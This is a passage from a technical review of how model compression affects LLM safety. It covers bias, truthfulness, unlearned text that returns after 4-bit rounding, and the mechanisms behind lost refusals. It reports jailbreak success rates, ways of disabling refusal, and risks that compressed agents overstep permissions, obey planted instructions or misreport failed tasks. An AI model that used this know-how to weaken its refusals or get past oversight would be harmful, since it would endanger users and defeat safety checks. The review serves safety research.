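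The measured rate also depends heavily on the judge. At 5.2 bits, Qwen3-8B, which is from the same family as the tested model, flagged less than a fifth as many answers as Claude. In a check on 160 answers, Claude and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed on 85%, while Qwen3-8B's verdicts were uncorrelated with either's. Claude's higher figures are therefore more credible. But Claude's scores stay roughly flat as precision falls and only Qwen3-8B's rise steadily, so Ferrara treats the claim that more compression means more bias as provisional.

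Some of the published examples are also doubtful. Ferrara lists 48 prompts on which the 1.1-bit build endorsed a stereotype at least once in six tries and the 5.2-bit build never did. A separate judge found no biased claim in ten of them. It did count a speech thanking colleagues from Bolivia and Ecuador for their dedication, which the user had asked for. One of the eight examples rated most severe is a prejudiced line that the user had requested for a character in a novel. The compressed model may have lost a refusal there, but it didn't produce the stereotype unprompted.

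The evidence that compression increases bias is stronger at very low precision. On CEB, a separate test of biased text continuations with about 960 answers per build, the independent judge flagged 13.5% of answers at 5.2 bits and 23.0% at 2.8 bits. On Google's Gemma-4-31B, the share of answers Claude flagged on the eight-language test rose from 27.6% at 4.9 bits to 31.7% at 2.2 bits. Compression below 3 bits therefore probably adds some bias, but the more common range between 16 and 5 bits is untested for open-ended answers in these two models.

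Ferrara suggests why refusal could survive compression while free writing becomes more biased. Rounding adds noise to the model's scores for the possible next tokens, and each bit removed doubles the noise. The model's choice changes only if the noise exceeds the gap between the preferred token and its rival. If the noise's standard deviation doubles from 1 to 2, the chance of a switch rises from practically zero to 0.003% when the gap is 8, and from 16% to 31% when the gap is 1. Developers train models directly to refuse harmful requests, which should produce wide gaps, but rarely train them to avoid stereotypes in free writing. This explanation is plausible, but it predicts a steady rise in bias that Claude's scores on the main test don't show. The gaps also can't be wide in every model, because Kadadekar's small AWQ and GPTQ copies lost many refusals.

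### Bias compared with the full-precision model

In *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025) did measure the originals, comparing four models with copies made by GPTQ, AWQ and SmoothQuant, which rounds activations as well as weights. Their bias score measures how strongly a model's answers to BBQ's unanswerable questions lean towards the stereotype, and zero is best. The table shows the AWQ copies of two models, along with accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test.

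| Precision | Llama-3.1-8B: bias | Llama-3.1-8B: knowledge | Qwen2.5-14B: bias | Qwen2.5-14B: knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 3.8 | 63.1 | 2.2 | 79.7 |
| 8 bits | 5.7 | 62.0 | 2.2 | 79.9 |
| 4 bits | 7.0 | 64.8 | 1.6 | 78.7 |
| 3 bits | 13.0 | 42.6 | 2.2 | 74.6 |

At 4 bits, Llama's bias score nearly doubled while its knowledge score rose slightly, so a quality check would have missed the change. At 3 bits the bias was much worse, but so was everything else. The same method never raised Qwen's bias score. Toxicity fell after quantization, and the models' statistical preference for stereotypical sentences over reversed ones weakened slightly. Even a single compressed model can therefore be more biased on one measure and less biased on another. Marcuzzi and colleagues also cite work from 2025 in which pruning whole structures tended to reduce bias, while AWQ increased it.

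*Quantization Undoes Alignment* followed individual questions to see where new bias appears. It tested three models at five precisions, asking each of 12,148 unanswerable BBQ questions five times at every precision. It then took the questions that the full-precision model had never answered with a stereotype and counted how many of them the compressed copy answered with a stereotype at least once.

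| Model | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | Rise in perplexity, 4 bits | Rise in perplexity, 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 10.5% | 83.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 2.8% | 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 27.5% |

Mistral-7B is the worrying case, since at 3 bits it gained stereotypes on more than a sixth of these questions while its perplexity rose by only a tenth. (The paper's abstract puts the perplexity rise at 4 bits below 3% for all three models, which its own results contradict.)

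The count includes changes in only one direction, like the count of lost refusals in the cache study. On questions that the original models nearly always answered with a stereotype, the answers changed in the other direction, and at 3 bits the share of stereotyped answers fell from 95.8% to 70.6%.

The averages also fit guessing better than they fit a return to prejudice. Across the three models, the share of "can't tell" answers fell from 76.4% at full precision to 63.1% at 3 bits, and stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2%. BBQ offers three options, so the third, naming the person the stereotype doesn't fit, must have gone from about 6.1% to 12.7%. The 13-point drop in "can't tell" answers therefore split almost evenly between the two people. These figures mainly show that a compressed model becomes less willing to say it doesn't know, though the researchers conclude that it falls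 back on stereotypes it absorbed in pretraining. Guessing is still harmful if someone uses the model to screen job applicants, because a guess about a person is unfair whether or not it matches the stereotype.

Qwen3.6-27B's BBQ score stayed flat down to 1.1 bits, unlike those of Mistral and Phi. Qwen is larger and newer, which alone may explain the difference. Ferrara also suggests that its training data may have included BBQ-style questions, in which case it may recognise the format and score well even if its other output is biased.

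### Truthfulness

Ordinary 4-bit rounding seems to do little harm to truthfulness. In *Quantized but Deceptive?*, Fu, Long and colleagues (2025) asked models to label simple factual statements as true or false. Llama-3.1-8B got 97.2% right at full precision, 96.8% after GPTQ and 95.1% after AWQ. Most other 4-bit copies also scored close to their full-precision originals.

The main exception was Qwen2.5-14B, whose score on pairs of statements joined by "and" fell from 91.8% to 73.7% after compression with AWQ. The GPTQ copy scored 93.4%, so the bit width alone can't explain the loss. The AWQ method or a faulty conversion seems a more likely cause.

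At 2 bits, model size made a big difference. Fu and colleagues used AQLM, which replaces groups of weights with entries from learned tables and which they class as post-training quantization. With AQLM, Mistral-7B's accuracy on negated statements fell from 86.2% to 52.7%, barely better than chance, while Llama-3-70B's fell only from 97.0% to 94.4%. Some of the study's other 2-bit models had an extra tuning step, so they are weaker evidence about training-free compression.

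The researchers also used TruthfulQA, whose 817 questions invite common misconceptions. In open-ended answers, Llama-3.1-8B was truthful 60.1% of the time at full precision and 59.6% and 59.2% of the time in two 4-bit versions. Llama-2-13B lost about three points. With 817 questions, differences of a point or two could easily be chance. However, a model can score well on truthfulness by saying very little, and the share of Llama-3.1-8B's answers that contained useful information fell from 27.5% to 23.3% with AWQ.

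Fu and colleagues base their most alarming conclusion on a different experiment, in which they told quantized models to act as a dishonest assistant that always lies. The models then often gave false labels, although the researchers could still use the models' activations to tell true statements from false ones. This is evidence that compression makes models less truthful only if the full-precision models resist the same instruction. A model trained to follow instructions may well obey it at any precision.

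### Knowledge that returns after rounding

Unlearning means training a model to lose specified knowledge, such as private data or copyrighted text, without retraining it from scratch. The usual procedure adjusts the weights to minimise

L_forget + α · L_retain

where the first term penalises the model for remembering the unwanted material, the second penalises it for getting worse at everything else, and α sets the balance. Gradient ascent, one common choice for the first term, simply makes the unwanted text less probable. Developers use small training steps to protect the model's other abilities, so the finished weights are very close to the old ones.

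Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, showed that rounding can undo unlearning. The first rounding example had a weight of 0.31 in a group whose largest weight is 0.92. If unlearning moves that weight to 0.32, rounding to 4 bits erases the change, because the levels are 0.131 apart and both numbers round to 0.263. At 8 bits the levels are 0.007 apart, so 0.31 rounds to 0.311 and 0.32 rounds to 0.319, and the change survives.

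The researchers trained some models to forget a set of BBC news articles and others to forget the Harry Potter novels. They used two unlearning methods, gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation (NPO), which treats the unwanted text as an example of a bad answer. In these runs they also trained the models on material the models were supposed to retain. The scores below measure how closely a model's continuation of a passage matches the real text.

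| Model | News, full precision | News, 4 bits | Novels, full precision | Novels, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 34.2 | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the text | 20.8 | 18.5 | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 17.9 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 33.2 | 0.4 | 66.0 |

After rounding to 4 bits, the NPO model could again reproduce nearly as much of the news text as the 4-bit original. Across the unlearning methods that tried to protect the model's other abilities, models kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. The 83% appears to be relative to the 4-bit original, which had itself lost some of the text. The 8-bit copies behaved much like the full-precision ones. GPTQ and AWQ were no better than plain rounding at keeping the knowledge removed, presumably because their general calibration text is unrelated to it.

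Zhang and colleagues simplify when they describe the step size as a threshold that a weight change has to exceed. A weight near the boundary between two levels can cross it after a tiny change. If weights were spread evenly between levels, a shift of 0.01 would push about 8% of them across at 4 bits, and each of those would jump by a full 0.131, so the average shift would be the same as before rounding. The theory therefore explains why the two rounded models are almost identical weight for weight, but the claim that forgetting fails depends on the experiments.

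Unlearning that changes the weights more should survive compression better. Zhang and colleagues tried a larger learning rate on only the parts of the network most involved in the unwanted knowledge. After 4-bit rounding, their NPO model reproduced none of the Harry Potter text, compared with a score of 66.0 without this change. But the same change cut the gradient ascent model's score on a truthfulness test from 35.1 to 0.2, and the researchers say the method is very sensitive to its settings.

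Later work tries to make larger changes in fewer places. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, freeze the original weights and put the unlearning into a LoRA adapter, so that the change is concentrated enough to survive rounding. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, update only the layers that matter most for forgetting. They tested this with several unlearning methods and report that the unlearning survives rounding substantially better.

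*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) gives results on the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues used. After 4-bit rounding, its model's score for reproducing the news text rose from 1.1 to 5.8, and its score for the novels stayed at 0.9. Its score for answering questions about the news articles rose more, from 19.4 to 28.8, but remained below the 33.1 that Zhang and colleagues measured for a model that had never trained on the articles. Most of the forgetting therefore seems to have survived.

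Developers have to apply these fixes before they release a model. If someone publishes a model that was unlearned the older way, any user can recover much of the forgotten text by making an ordinary 4-bit copy, possibly without meaning to. Unlearning dangerous technical knowledge may work differently from unlearning a novel, since a model learns such knowledge from many documents and could reconstruct it from related facts. But a developer who relies on unlearning to remove it should test the 4-bit version too.

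### Reasoning traces and agents

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and software can let them use tools and act over many steps. Reasoning could offset some of the damage from compression, because the model may notice and correct a mistake. It could also add to the damage, because errors compound as the text gets longer.

When Ferrara turned reasoning on, the stereotype rate in Qwen3.6-27B fell from 4.2% to 2.3% at 5.2 bits and from 5.3% to 2.3% at 2.8 bits. Reasoning made no difference in Gemma-4-31B at 4.9 bits, where 18 of 480 answers endorsed a stereotype with or without it. Qwen3-8B judged all of these answers, and its verdicts were uncorrelated with those of the independent judges, so even the improvement in Qwen3.6-27B is uncertain.

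Marcuzzi and colleagues included two reasoning models, one built on Llama and one on Qwen. With 3-bit AWQ, the Llama-based reasoning model's bias score rose from 4.8 to 5.9, while that of ordinary Llama-3.1-8B rose from 3.8 to 13.0. The Qwen-based reasoning model's score rose from 2.6 to 4.3, while the ordinary Qwen model's didn't change, so a reasoning model isn't necessarily the safer one to compress.

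Existing results on compressed agents mostly concern ability, such as Kimi K2's loss of skill at using tools when Lasby and colleagues pruned its experts. Small differences have more chances to matter in a long task. If a compressed agent chooses differently from the original at 1% of steps, it has a 63% chance of departing from the original's path at least once in 100 steps. Most departures would be harmless, but one might be a deleted file or a payment to the wrong account.

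Ferrara, Marcuzzi and colleagues, and Fu and colleagues all scored single answers. The cache study tested whole conversations, but measured only whether the model declined a harmful request. None of them measured whether a compressed agent stays within its permissions, ignores instructions planted in a web page, or honestly reports that a task failed. Nor did they check whether a compressed model's written reasoning still matches what it then does, which matters to anyone who supervises the model by reading that reasoning. Researchers could test all of this by giving the original and compressed models the same tasks in a sealed environment, several times each, and counting unauthorised actions.

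## Why refusal can weaken while ability holds

Some compressed models refuse fewer harmful requests while their other abilities barely change, as Mistral-7B did in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*. Researchers have proposed several partly overlapping explanations. Most point to a change inside the model during compression, but a change that accompanies the loss of refusals may not have caused it. A good explanation should also predict which compressed copies stop refusing, since many still do refuse.

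### Compression methods have no term for refusal

The simplest explanation is that compression methods preserve whatever matters on their sample text, which is usually general text. Suppose one weight of 0.5 multiplies an input that has a norm of 0.1 on general text but 5 on harmful requests, and another weight of 0.3 multiplies an input that always has a norm of 1. Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its magnitude by the norm of its input. On general text, the first weight scores 0.05 and the second 0.3, so Wanda deletes the first. If the sample text were harmful requests, the first weight would score 2.5 and Wanda would keep it.

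Chhabra and Khalili tested this by pruning Llama-2-7B Chat and Llama-3-8B Instruct with their two calibration sets, one of refused harmful instructions and one of general instructions. They deleted half the weights with Wanda each time, and also pruned Llama-2 by magnitude. They then gave the models 100 harmful requests that weren't in the calibration set. The table shows the percentage of answers without a refusal phrase, which they counted as successful attacks.

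| Model | Pruning | Plain requests | With adversarial text added | Manipulated sampling, chat format | Manipulated sampling, no chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | None | 16 | 9 | 0.6 | 27 |
| Llama-2-7B | Wanda, refusals | 17 | 13 | 0 | 26 |
| Llama-2-7B | Wanda, general text | 17 | 24 | 2.2 | 31.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | Magnitude | 60 | 35 | 1 | 49.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 1 | 1 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
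| Llama-3-8B | Wanda, refusals | 1 | 4 | 7 | 7.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | Wanda, general text | 4 | 13 | 11.2 | 12 |

In both models, the copy calibrated on refusals did at least as well as the copy calibrated on general text in every column. With only 100 requests, many of the individual gaps could be due to chance, but their consistency is some evidence that the calibration text matters. Calibrating on refusals reduced ability only slightly. On five tests of reading and common sense, the Llama-2 copies averaged 59.5% when calibrated on refusals and 61.2% on general text. The Llama-3 copies averaged 61.4% and 61.7%, respectively.

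The result for the magnitude-pruned Llama-2 is harder to interpret because the model averaged only 53.6% on the same five tests. Some of its 60% compliance rate on plain requests may come from broken text, which keyword scoring counts as compliance. The calibration and test requests also both came from AdvBench, so calibrating on refusals might help less with other kinds of request.

Calibration on ordinary text may also have contributed to the large losses Kadadekar found with GPTQ. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 146* (2026), which gives fuller tables of what appear to be Kadadekar's measurements of the models' internals, notes that GPTQ was calibrated on C4 web text without harmful prompts. It suggests that the rounding sharpened the models' predictions for typical text but degraded the weights that distinguish refusing from complying.

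Nearly all compression methods lack a term for refusal, yet their effects on refusal differ widely. In Kadadekar's tests, Q4_K_M copies refused about as often as the originals, while some 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ copies refused far less. None of these three methods has such a term, so its absence can't explain why some copies lose refusals while others keep them.

### Refusing and answering depend on different weights

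A model could lose its refusals and keep its abilities if the two depended on different weights. Wei and colleagues (2024) found that less than 3% of a model's weights contributed to its safety training. Orgad, Wei and colleagues built on this result in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), asking which weights a model needs to write a harmful answer once it has failed to refuse.

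In one study, researchers scored each weight by multiplying it by the gradient of the loss on harmful answers, which estimates how much less probable those answers would become without the weight. They then set the highest-scoring weights to zero, sparing any that also mattered for ordinary instructions. In Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion weights, deleting between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the weights sharply reduced harmful answers. That is only 40,000 to 80,000 weights in the Llama model. Most ability scores held up, although the models followed instructions less well and refused some harmless requests.

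The pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain why they were harmful. Conversely, impairing refusal left the ability to write harmful answers intact. Orgad and colleagues also found that refusal depends on a few consecutive layers, while harmful answers depend on weights spread more widely. Compression that damages only those few layers could therefore make a model dangerous by weakening refusal while leaving it able to answer.

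Their results also suggest why some compressed copies refuse more often than the originals. A model complies more if compression mainly damages the weights behind refusal, but if it mainly damages the weights behind harmful answers, the model may fall back on refusing, as the pruned models did, or produce broken text. The same copy could show both kinds of damage on different requests.

However, Orgad and colleagues chose which weights to delete, while ordinary compression doesn't target these weights. Deleting a similar number of random weights didn't reduce harmful answers in the same way. Rounding changes nearly every weight slightly, and the importance of a few weights doesn't show that rounding harms them more than others. The separation may not exist in every model. It was clearer in models with safety training than in their pretrained versions, and Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had no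 explicit safety training, didn't show it after the researchers disabled refusal.

### Whether the refusal direction moves

Another explanation concerns activations. To find what distinguishes harmful requests, researchers average a layer's activations over many harmful prompts, do the same for harmless prompts, and subtract:

r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

The difference-in-means method finds the refusal direction, r, by subtracting the average activations for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. Suppose each list of activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for harmful prompts and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Then r would be (2, 0), because only the first number separates the two kinds of prompt.

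Chhabra and Khalili computed r from 128 prompts of each kind. Each combination of layer and token position after the user's request gives a different candidate, so they chose the one that affected refusal most on 32 further prompts of each kind. In all their compressed copies, one direction still controlled refusal. Suppressing it made the copies answer many more harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

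Pruning changed both where they found that direction and which way it pointed. They measured the change in orientation by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, the similarity is 0.995 between (2, 0) and (2, 0.2), and 0.45 between (2, 0) and (1, 2). In this table, "last" means the final token before the model starts its reply.

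| Model | Compression | Layer, before → after | Token position, before → after | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Wanda, refusals | 14 → 12 | last → fifth from last | 0.351 |
| Llama-2-7B | Wanda, general text | 14 → 14 | last → fifth from last | 0.539 |
| Llama-2-7B | Magnitude | 14 → 12 | last → fifth from last | 0.337 |
| Llama-2-7B | LLM.int8() | 14 → 14 | last → last | 0.996 |
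| Llama-2-7B | AWQ | 14 → 14 | last → last | 0.996 |
| Llama-3-8B | Wanda, refusals | 12 → 13 | unclear | 0.732 |
| Llama-3-8B | Wanda, general text | 12 → 12 | fifth from last → fifth from last | 0.902 |
| Llama-3-8B | LLM.int8() | 12 → 12 | fifth from last → fifth from last | 0.99 |
| Llama-3-8B | AWQ | 12 → 12 | fifth from last → fifth from last | 0.994 |

(The paper puts the original Llama-3 direction at the last token in one row and at the fifth from last in the other three, so the position probably didn't move in the unclear case either.)

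Chhabra and Khalili conclude that quantized models are safer than pruned ones because they keep the original refusal direction. Among the pruned copies, however, a larger change in direction didn't mean weaker refusal. In both models, calibrating on refusals changed the direction more than calibrating on general text did, yet the copy calibrated on refusals resisted attacks better. When adversarial text was added to the requests, the Llama-2 copy calibrated on refusals complied 13% of the time, with a similarity of 0.351 to the original direction. The copy calibrated on general text complied 24% of the time, with a similarity of 0.539.

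Part of the refusal direction's apparent turn may come from how it was measured. Chhabra and Khalili sometimes compared directions taken from different positions, and even an unpruned model could have quite different directions at its last token and its fifth from last. When the position stayed the same, as in Llama-3 pruned on general text, the similarity was still 0.902. Even so, that pruned model complied with 13% of requests with adversarial text added, up from 1%, so a model can lose resistance without its refusal direction moving to a new position.

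The comparison with quantization is also incomplete, because they report no attack scores for the quantized copies and rely instead on the 2024 finding by Hong and colleagues that quantized models were more trustworthy. They give the compression rate as 50% for every method, which for quantization means about 8 bits per weight. Refusal usually changes little at 8 bits, and larger losses appear at lower precisions, which the comparison doesn't test.

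They did find that strengthening the original direction inside the pruned copies made most of the attacks less successful, which shows that the direction affects refusal. But strengthening it would probably make any model refuse more, whether or not pruning had moved the direction, so this result doesn't show that the movement caused the losses.

### A narrow margin at the first words

A model could also lose a refusal at the first word or two of its reply. If a refusing and a complying opening have similar scores, a small rounding error can change which one the model picks and so decide the whole reply. Kaya gives a similar explanation for the labels that flipped in 8-bit copies.

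Suppose a model scores three possible openings for its reply to a harmful request and always picks the highest-scoring one. If two requests have the same original scores, rounding adds slightly different errors to each.

| Opening | Original score | Request A after rounding | Request B after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't" | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| "Unfortunately" | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| "Sure" | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.7 |

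The original model refuses requests A and B, opening both replies with "I can't". The rounded model answers request A and still refuses request B, but opens that refusal differently. No score changed by more than 0.3.

An error large enough to reverse a refusal can do little harm on ordinary text and barely change a quality score. If the model's score (logit) for the right next word is 3 points above that of its only rival, the right word has a probability of 95.3%. Reducing the gap to 2.7 lowers the probability to 93.7%. Even if rounding did this at every word, perplexity would rise by only about 1.7%, and a model that always picked the top word would write the same text.

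The example also fits the changes in refusal wording that Kadadekar used to build the stability index. Across the 45 compressed copies, lost refusals correlated most strongly with more varied openings (0.78), then with longer refusals (0.66) and less use of the model's most common opening (0.56). If rounding narrows or reverses the gaps between openings, the model will refuse some requests in different words and comply with others, so varied wording and lost refusals would increase together. But general damage to a model could also make its wording more varied, and Kadadekar didn't measure the gaps between refusing and complying openings.

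The KV-cache experiments give direct evidence that the first words matter in at least one model. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* reports that Qwen-2.5-7B's replies differed from the original's at the first token in every case. Mistral-7B's replies began to differ anywhere from the first token to the 31st, so a narrow margin at the first word can't fully explain Mistral's losses.

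Random errors also do not easily explain the largest losses. If a model chose between only two openings, one refusing and one complying, and rounding pushed its scores either way equally often, rounding would reverse at most half of the refusals, however large the errors. Qwen-2.5-7B lost about 90% of its refusals with a 4-bit cache. More than two possible openings would raise the limit, since many of them lead to compliance, but a loss that large still suggests that rounding removed much of the signal that made the model refuse, so that it answered as it would any other request.

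### Outlier channels in the KV cache

In *The Channel Geometry of Refusal* (ICML 2026), Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou argue that rounding a cache could remove that signal because outlier channels make the rounding coarser for every channel that shares their scale. Suppose an outlier channel covers a range of 30 and the channel that carries the refusal signal covers a range of 1.5. If they share a scale, 4-bit rounding divides the range of 30 into 15 steps of 2, so every value in the refusal channel rounds to one of at most two levels. With its own scale, the refusal channel would have steps of 0.1.

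They measure how much separate scales help with a score called per-channel reduction, or PCR:

PCR = 1 − (refusals lost with a scale per channel) / (refusals lost with one shared scale)

To calculate it, they first rounded one layer's cache at a time to 3 bits, left the others in full precision, and counted how many of the original refusals became compliance. They then compared the two kinds of scale at the layer where the most refusals were lost. The fourth column here is calculated from the third and the PCR.

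| Model | Most sensitive layer | Refusals lost, shared scale | Refusals lost, scale per channel | PCR | Layers that each cost over 10% of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 1 | 5.4% | 0% | 100% | 0 of 42 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 1 | 33.3% | about 4% | 87.5% | 5 of 30 |
| Mistral-7B | 3 | 34.2% | about 8% | 76.9% | 12 of 32 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 3 | 19.6% | about 6% | 70.0% | 3 of 32 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0 | 68.8% | about 31% | 54.5% | 8 of 28 |
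| Yi-1.5-9B | 31 | 23.5% | about 12% | 50.0% | 33 of 48 |

Xu and colleagues sort models into three failure modes.

- Outlier-crushes-safety: the refusal signal lies in ordinary channels, and the outliers make the rounding too coarse for them. Separate scales restore most refusals, so PCR is high.
- Outlier-as-safety: the refusal signal lies in the outlier channels themselves, so separate scales help little and PCR is low.
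- Multi-layer dilution: the signal is spread over many layers, each of which loses some of it, so fixing one layer isn't enough.

The evidence for the first mode is good because it comes from an intervention. Changing only how the channels share scales, at the same number of bits, restored most of the lost refusals in DeepSeek and Mistral. Gemma's perfect score is weaker evidence, since the test probably used 63 prompts, and 5.4% of those is about three. Rounding only the keys accounted for at least 76% of the damage in eight of the nine main models. This fits the explanation, because the cache's outliers are mostly in the keys, where the rounding error was 4 to 87 times larger than in the values.

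The second mode has little support. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* treats a PCR below 30% as low, but none of its eleven models scored below 50%. It also describes the mode in two incompatible ways. In one passage, a shared scale already represents the refusal channels well because their range is about as wide as the outliers', but in another the shared scale is too coarse for them. If the first description is right, it is unclear why rounding would weaken refusal.

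The third mode, dilution across many layers, is well documented in Yi-1.5-9B, where 33 of 48 layers could each reduce the model's refusals by more than a tenth. The researchers also use it to explain why LLaMA-3.1-8B lost more refusals when each group of 64 neighbouring channels got its own scale. But it explains that result poorly, because only three of LLaMA's 32 layers were that sensitive.

The study also gives a general reason why perplexity can miss the damage. Perplexity reflects the whole list of activations, while refusal depends on a few directions in it. If those directions carry a hundredth of the average signal strength, the same rounding noise is a hundred times larger relative to the refusal signal than to the average signal. The researchers claim that refusal is between 100 and 1,000 times more vulnerable than the full list. However, their argument assumes that the refusal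 directions are that weak, and they seem to have chosen the signal strengths to match the observed gap between refusal and perplexity. They did find that rounding error lay 8.2 times more strongly along the refusal direction in a model with a low PCR than in one with a high PCR, which links the two accounts.

*The Channel Geometry of Refusal* uses the three modes to address a disagreement about whether one direction or several independent ones govern refusal. Xu and colleagues argue that refusal ranges from concentrated, as in Qwen-2.5-7B, to widely distributed, and that the post-training recipe, not the architecture, determines where a model falls. This is hard to show by comparing finished models, which differ in both. Nguyen and colleagues held the training data and settings fixed and found that both recipe and architecture matter. In Llama and Qwen, plain fine-tuning and preference training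 made the refusal direction strongest in the middle layers, while training on written-out reasoning made its strength rise gradually through the network. In Gemma, preference training made the direction strongest in the late layers instead.

### Probing the copies that stopped refusing

The cache explanation doesn't directly cover quantized weights, where the activations stay in higher precision. Kadadekar examined the internals of 17 versions of six models: the full-precision originals, six GPTQ copies and five AWQ copies. He used four probes to test whether any internal measurement could identify the "hidden danger" copies, which refused less often while their quality scores held up. The table shows the seven AWQ and GPTQ copies in that group, with internal figures from Banterhearts. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible first tokens, so a negative change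 means the model became more certain of its first token.

| Copy | Refusals lost (points) | Similarity of refusal direction | Change in first-token entropy | Error in safety-associated neurons, relative to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | 68.2 | 0.980 | −0.394 | 1.50 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AWQ | 61.8 | 0.985 | +0.073 | 1.29 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | 55.5 | 0.995 | +0.083 | 1.19 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | 22.7 | 0.991 | −0.052 | 1.30 |
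| Llama-3.2-3B, GPTQ | 20.9 | 0.982 | −0.219 | 1.50 |
| Mistral-7B, AWQ | 15.9 | 0.999 | +0.061 | 1.26 |
| Mistral-7B, GPTQ | 12.3 | 0.998 | −0.109 | 1.34 |

The refusal direction's similarity to the original stayed above 0.97 in every compressed copy, including those that had lost most of their refusals. This confirms, at 4 bits, Chhabra and Khalili's finding that quantization preserves the direction, but contradicts their inference that preserving it keeps a model safe. In Phi-2, the clearest case, the similarity was 0.995 but the refusal rate fell by 55.5 points.

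The measurements also don't support the idea that rounding weakens the refusal signal without turning it, a change that cosine similarity would miss because it ignores a vector's length. In Llama-3.2-1B, the length of the direction was 4.70 at full precision, 4.73 with AWQ and 4.63 with GPTQ. Banterhearts found that hidden-danger copies had shorter directions on average (19.0, against 54.9 for the other four copies) and suggests that a weak signal leaves less room for error. But those four copies were all Qwen models, so the comparison is between Qwen and everything else. Activations also differ in scale between models, so Nguyen and colleagues divided by the average activation size before comparing directions.

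The first-token probe tests the narrow-margin explanation only indirectly. GPTQ made the first token more certain in five of the six models. In Llama-3.2-1B, the average probability of the most likely first token on harmful prompts rose from 29% to 37%, even though the model stopped refusing most of them. This shows that a compressed model can stop refusing without becoming less sure how to start. The narrow-margin explanation could still be right, because entropy doesn't depend on which opening the model prefers. A model that gives "Sure" a probability of 90% has about the same entropy as one that gives "I can't" 90%.

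For the neuron probe, Kadadekar took the 5% of neurons in each tested layer whose activations differed most between harmful and harmless prompts, and called them safety-associated. On average, these neurons had 1.39 times as much quantization error as the others, and the ratio was above 1 in all 11 copies. But the ratio averaged 1.34 in the hidden-danger copies and 1.50 in the rest, so more error in these neurons didn't mean more hidden danger. The ratio may also partly reflect activation size, since a neuron whose activation varies a lot between prompts will probably have larger absolute errors whatever its function.

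The probes' failure to predict isn't conclusive, because two of the four copies outside the hidden-danger group, both of Qwen2.5-1.5B, had lost refusals as well as quality. The comparison therefore didn't separate copies that refuse from copies that don't. Kadadekar also correlated the probes with the index of refusal wording, not with refusal itself. Among the seven copies in the table, those with less similar directions tended to lose more refusals, but seven copies from four models are too few to show much. Kadadekar presents the probes as descriptive and doesn't claim that the extra neuron error causes the lost refusals.

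The causal explanation for KV-cache rounding has the best support, because changing how channels share scales brought refusals back in several models. For pruning, changing the calibration text affected refusal in two models. The refusal direction also shifted when refusal weakened, but this is only a correlation, and the size of the shift didn't track the size of the loss. Orgad and colleagues showed that refusing and producing harmful answers depend on different weights, but not that ordinary compression damages one set more than the other.

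The large losses in 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ copies remain unexplained. For a more direct test, researchers could make several 4-bit copies of one model with different calibration texts and check that each conversion worked. They could then measure the gap between refusing and complying openings on every harmful prompt at full precision. If narrow gaps are the cause, the prompts with the smallest gaps should flip from refusal to compliance first, and fewer of them should flip in copies calibrated on refusals.

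## Ways to keep safety behaviours without retraining

Researchers have tried to restore lost refusals without knowing exactly why compression removes them. Some methods bring the compressed model closer to the original, which should restore both its refusals and its willingness to answer harmless requests. Others push the model towards refusing, which can make it refuse harmless requests too. Each team tested its own method, usually against competing methods it had set up itself, so the gains may be smaller when other people use the methods.

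### Finer scales for the KV cache

The repair for a rounded KV cache has been tested the most widely. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* sets out a procedure for any model and bit width. The operator tests the layers one at a time on at least 50 harmful prompts to see which is most sensitive and how many others matter. The operator then calculates the most sensitive layer's per-channel reduction (PCR), the share of lost refusals that return when each channel has its own scale.

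If the PCR is low, the operator keeps the sensitive layers at 16 bits. If it is high, the operator gives each group of 64 neighbouring channels its own scale. If it is in between, or if many layers are sensitive, the operator combines the two fixes. The procedure takes about 35 minutes on a graphics processor and uses no gradient descent, so it is strictly training-free.

The table shows the percentage of refusals on AdvBench's 520 harmful requests that each model lost before and after the repair.

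| Model | Cache bits | Fix | Lost before | Lost after | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 | 2 layers at 16 bits | 90.3 | 1.9 | 97.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | Groups of 64 | 91.8 | 2.7 | 97.0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2 | Groups of 64 | 46.2 | 2.5 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3 | Groups of 64 | 51.6 | 7.6 | 85.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 | 15 layers at 16 bits | 43.8 | 6.9 | 84.2 |
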